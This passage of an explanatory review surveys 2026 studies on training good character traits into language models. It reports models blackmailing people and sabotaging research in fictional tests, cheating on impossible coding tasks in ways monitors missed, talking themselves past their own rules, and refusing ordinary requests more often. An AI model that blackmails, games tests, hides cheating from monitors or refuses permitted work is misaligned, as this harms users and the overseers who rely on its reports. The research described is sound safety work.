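### OpenAI's fifteen traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. They chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction or shutdown), and twelve domains, from medicine and law to creative writing and games. A language model wrote conversations that each combined a trait with a domain and came with a rubric. In one, a user wants to brighten the lights on 620 warehouse robots by updating their software before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, while most of the robots are busy. The rubric rewards an answer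 that finds the least risky plan, limits any update to a few robots, sets conditions for stopping, and admits the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5 per cent of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. A baseline model started from the same point and was trained with the same amount of computing on ordinary data alone. On the researchers' own test of the traits, the model trained with the conversations scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The table shows how models with the new training did on tests built by other people, or by OpenAI for other purposes.

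| Training and tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domains, all outside tests | 44 of 53 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| All domains, tests based on real user traffic | 14 of 16 | – | – | +3.6 |
| Health only, non-health tests | 17 of 19 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

The last row comes from the most convincing experiment. The 5 per cent consisted entirely of health conversations, yet the model improved on tests unrelated to health. On impossible programming tasks that invite cheating, it scored 40.0 per cent for behaving properly, compared with 13.6 per cent for the baseline. It was also less deceptive in its written reasoning. On a general misalignment test it gained only 3.7 points, which could easily be chance. In the opposite experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues left out all health and science conversations, and the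 model still improved on health tests.

Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. The resulting model didn't improve significantly on any of ten outside tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The benefit therefore came from what was rewarded, and practice with difficult conversations wasn't enough.

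A model might also score well because it has learned to recognise tests. The second row of the table is some evidence against this, since its prompts came from real use. The average gain on those prompts was smaller, but the tests also measured different things, which could explain the difference.

### How much of the gain is refusal?

The trained model refused more often than the baseline. Its refusal rate was 23.9 per cent on the safety tests, compared with 13.2 per cent, and 2.7 per cent on everyday chats, compared with 1.5 per cent. Refusing is sometimes the right answer, but it is also an easy way for a model to avoid doing anything wrong.

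To exclude the effect of refusals, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average gain was 0.199 on the seven tests that measured traits it had been rewarded for, and 0.061 on the other 13. The model's large overall gain on a test of scheming almost disappeared (0.002), but its gain on the impossible programming tasks remained large (0.218). Some behaviour clearly improved without refusals, but less broadly than one would conclude from the figure of 44 out of 53.

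### Harmful prompts and retraining

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training by telling the model, before health conversations, to play a character such as a bad source of medical advice. Across five tests, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. When the models were told to play a character that gives forbidden mental health responses, the baseline's score fell to 0.184 but the trained model's fell only to 0.423. Both models improved by about the same amount when told to play a careful medical adviser. The trained model could therefore still take on a role but was harder to push into a harmful one.

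They also trained models to give bad medical advice, as in experiments on emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model guidelines | −0.27 | −0.16 |

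Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but in the trained model the damage spread much less to other behaviour. This looks like the durability a developer would want for civility. However, the comparison model hadn't been through any of this reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with the traits. Results from He and colleagues make this a serious possibility, because their reinforcement learning repairs also outlasted supervised ones, even though the rewards came from an ordinary judge model.

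### What this implies for aggression

The researchers' own test covers seven of the fifteen traits: truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and assumptions, corrigibility, planning for what could go wrong, protecting the weaker party when power is unequal, resisting decisions based on status, and applying the same standards to everyone. Neither aggression nor its absence is among them. An honest, fair-minded person can have a terrible temper, and a model could likewise do well on all seven traits and still respond aggressively to a user who insults it.

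The training set, however, also included a trait called "de-escalatory firmness", which means handling conflict calmly without giving in or escalating. Another trait rewarded answers that preserve people's safety and dignity and avoid coercion. The model therefore had some direct practice at handling quarrels civilly, but the seven-trait test doesn't measure whether it learned to do so. If the model did turn out to be less hostile, the improvement might come from this practice rather than from honesty or fairness carrying over.

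Some of the outside tests come closer to aggression. The trained model did better than the baseline on *Machiavelli*, in which a model plays text adventures and can gain points by harming others. The non-health tests also included one for blackmail. Both tests are closer to proactive aggression than to losing one's temper.

Hostility may well have declined too, since 44 of 53 outside tests improved, but this is uncertain because three tests got significantly worse and the correlations between tests are weak. The obvious next experiment would leave de-escalation and dignity out of the training, then have people insult the model and the baseline in the same ways.

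Rewarding a model directly for staying calm without giving in is also promising, because it discourages both insults and flattery. Penalising hostility can teach the model to agree with everyone.

### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, from an investigation into why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in fictional tests. In these tests, a model working as an agent finds an unethical way to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats without tools, so models acting as agents fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Models also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the account in which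 hostile behaviour survives in situations that preference training rarely covered.

The researchers tried several sets of supervised examples on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows average scores across tests for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens (millions) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 | 15% |
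| AI resists them and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | About 1% |
| AI advises a *user* who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour without the reasons helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the AI resisting a temptation much like the ones in the tests. The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it, were far less similar to the tests but worked as well as 28 times as much of the other data. Their quality mattered a great deal, as misaligned behaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues skipped a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution better.

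More importantly, training on situations like those in the tests reduced misalignment on the tests but not on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour, while the model trained on advice did better on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Direct training can therefore make a test useless as a warning without fixing most of the problem.

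Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. The best mixture reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was about blackmail. Some showed an AI setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations, which is close to what an assistant needs to do when a user provokes it. The researchers didn't test how the models answered abusive users, and they aren't sure which features of the stories mattered. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness, so it encouraged similar behaviour.

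Most of these experiments used supervised examples instead of a reward. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Disagreement about how far it spreads

Seven months later, another team at the same company was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems.

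The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained directly on situations like those in the tests, and they tested their better methods on only three kinds of temptation and one audit. People use Claude in far more situations than that. These results suggest that training on good examples with reasons generalises better than training on good examples alone, but that neither generalises well enough for developers to stop checking how the model behaves.

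Narrow fixes can also have broad effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten faults, such as deception and flattery, one fault at a time. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and in audits with longer conversations. So a broad effect doesn't prove that a developer has trained a character. Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether these improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

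### When later training rewards the opposite

A good character is of limited use if the next stage of training destroys it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a character and then rewarded it for breaking its own rules.

Researchers wrote three constitutions that shared five rules. A model had to refuse to help with serious harm, tell the truth, do its tasks without exploiting the way they were graded, side with America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two rules make it easy to check whether the training worked, because the original model has no such preferences. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules, another gave only its own authority as the reason, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Training used invented documents, then supervised examples, and finally reinforcement learning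 in which a judge model rewarded the models for following the constitution. Afterwards the models almost always chose the right cheeses and the American company, and they gave fewer harmful answers than the original when someone disguised a dangerous request as a maths problem.

Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering these disguised requests, while still penalising harmful answers to undisguised ones. The original model's rate of harmful answers to new disguised requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The models with a trained character had reached 60 per cent by then, and caught up by 120 steps. Rewarding them for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the rise further, but still left them at 65 per cent.

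This gives little protection. If each training step adds a constant amount to the log odds of a harmful answer, the original model's rise from 8 to 82 per cent implies an increase of about 0.066 per step. The gap between 60 and 82 per cent is then equivalent to a delay of around 17 steps. A model trained without the rule against harm was delayed by about as much, so the delay didn't depend on having that rule.

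The trained character did affect how the models reasoned. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same training. One treated a shiv, an improvised knife, as "just a small weapon", and another reasoned that credit card fraud was a "non-lethal crime". Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, or arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. Reminding the models of their constitution didn't make them refuse again.

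In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3 to 38 per cent, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Adding questions about the constitution, which made up roughly a quarter of the training, didn't reduce cheating. On another set of tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where it was harder to spot.

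Some of the character survived. On simple written tasks, unlike those in the second experiment, the models still cheated about half as often as the original model. After the training on disguised requests, the original model lied more than before, but these models lied hardly any more. Their taste in cheese mostly lasted, but their preference for America often faded, even when the later training didn't oppose it.

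The reasons in the constitution made little difference, which seems to contradict Kutasov and colleagues. But their examples discussed the moral issues of each case, whereas the constitution justified a rule against harm on the grounds that "America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI", which is a rather odd moral reason. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one character per constitution, on one fairly small model, and deliberately made the rewards for misbehaviour extreme.

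None of this training rewarded hostility. The closest measure is a set of blackmail-style tests, on which two of the three characters behaved somewhat worse than the original model even before the opposing training. Rewarding harmful answers then made every model worse. If an agent learned in simulated negotiations that threats work, a civil character would probably delay the threats but not prevent them. The agent might also start calling them firm bargaining.

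### Compared with a penalty

Rewarding good traits has the better record of changing behaviour beyond the situations used in training. A hostility penalty can directly affect only the hostility its scorer detects, while five per cent of health data changed how a model behaved when programming. But nobody has compared the two approaches on hostility, with the same model and the same abusive users. For an open insult that any classifier would catch, a penalty is more dependable because it doesn't rely on training in other traits to reduce hostility, which it may not do.

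Training on good traits may protect a model against harmful instructions and some retraining, but that protection failed when Khursheed and colleagues steadily rewarded the opposite traits. A penalty can stay in the reward during later training and apply to the prompts where misbehaviour would otherwise score well. If a threat gains an agent two extra points in a negotiation, a penalty of three turns that gain into a loss of one, as long as the scorer detects the threat. The two approaches can also be combined, so that training on good traits makes threats rare at the start and the penalty stops them from increasing the reward later.

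Either approach can make a model harder to monitor. Google's misplaced penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, and Khursheed and colleagues found that monitors missed more cheating by models with a trained character. Jagadeesh and colleagues found no such problem. In their scheming test, training on good traits raised a monitor's score from 0.740 to 0.907. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of good cases it correctly cleared.

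Training good traits takes little computing, since three million tokens of advice is a small dataset. OpenAI's model also did at least as well as the baseline on tests of science, maths and programming. Most of the effort goes into writing varied situations and rubrics, and rewriting answers until they are good enough. A penalty needs only a hostility score for each answer and regular checks that the scorer still works.

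In a service with 100 million ordinary conversations a day, a rise in the refusal rate from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent would mean 1.2 million more refusals daily. Some of those would be justified, but users would probably notice the increase long before they noticed a drop in already rare insults.
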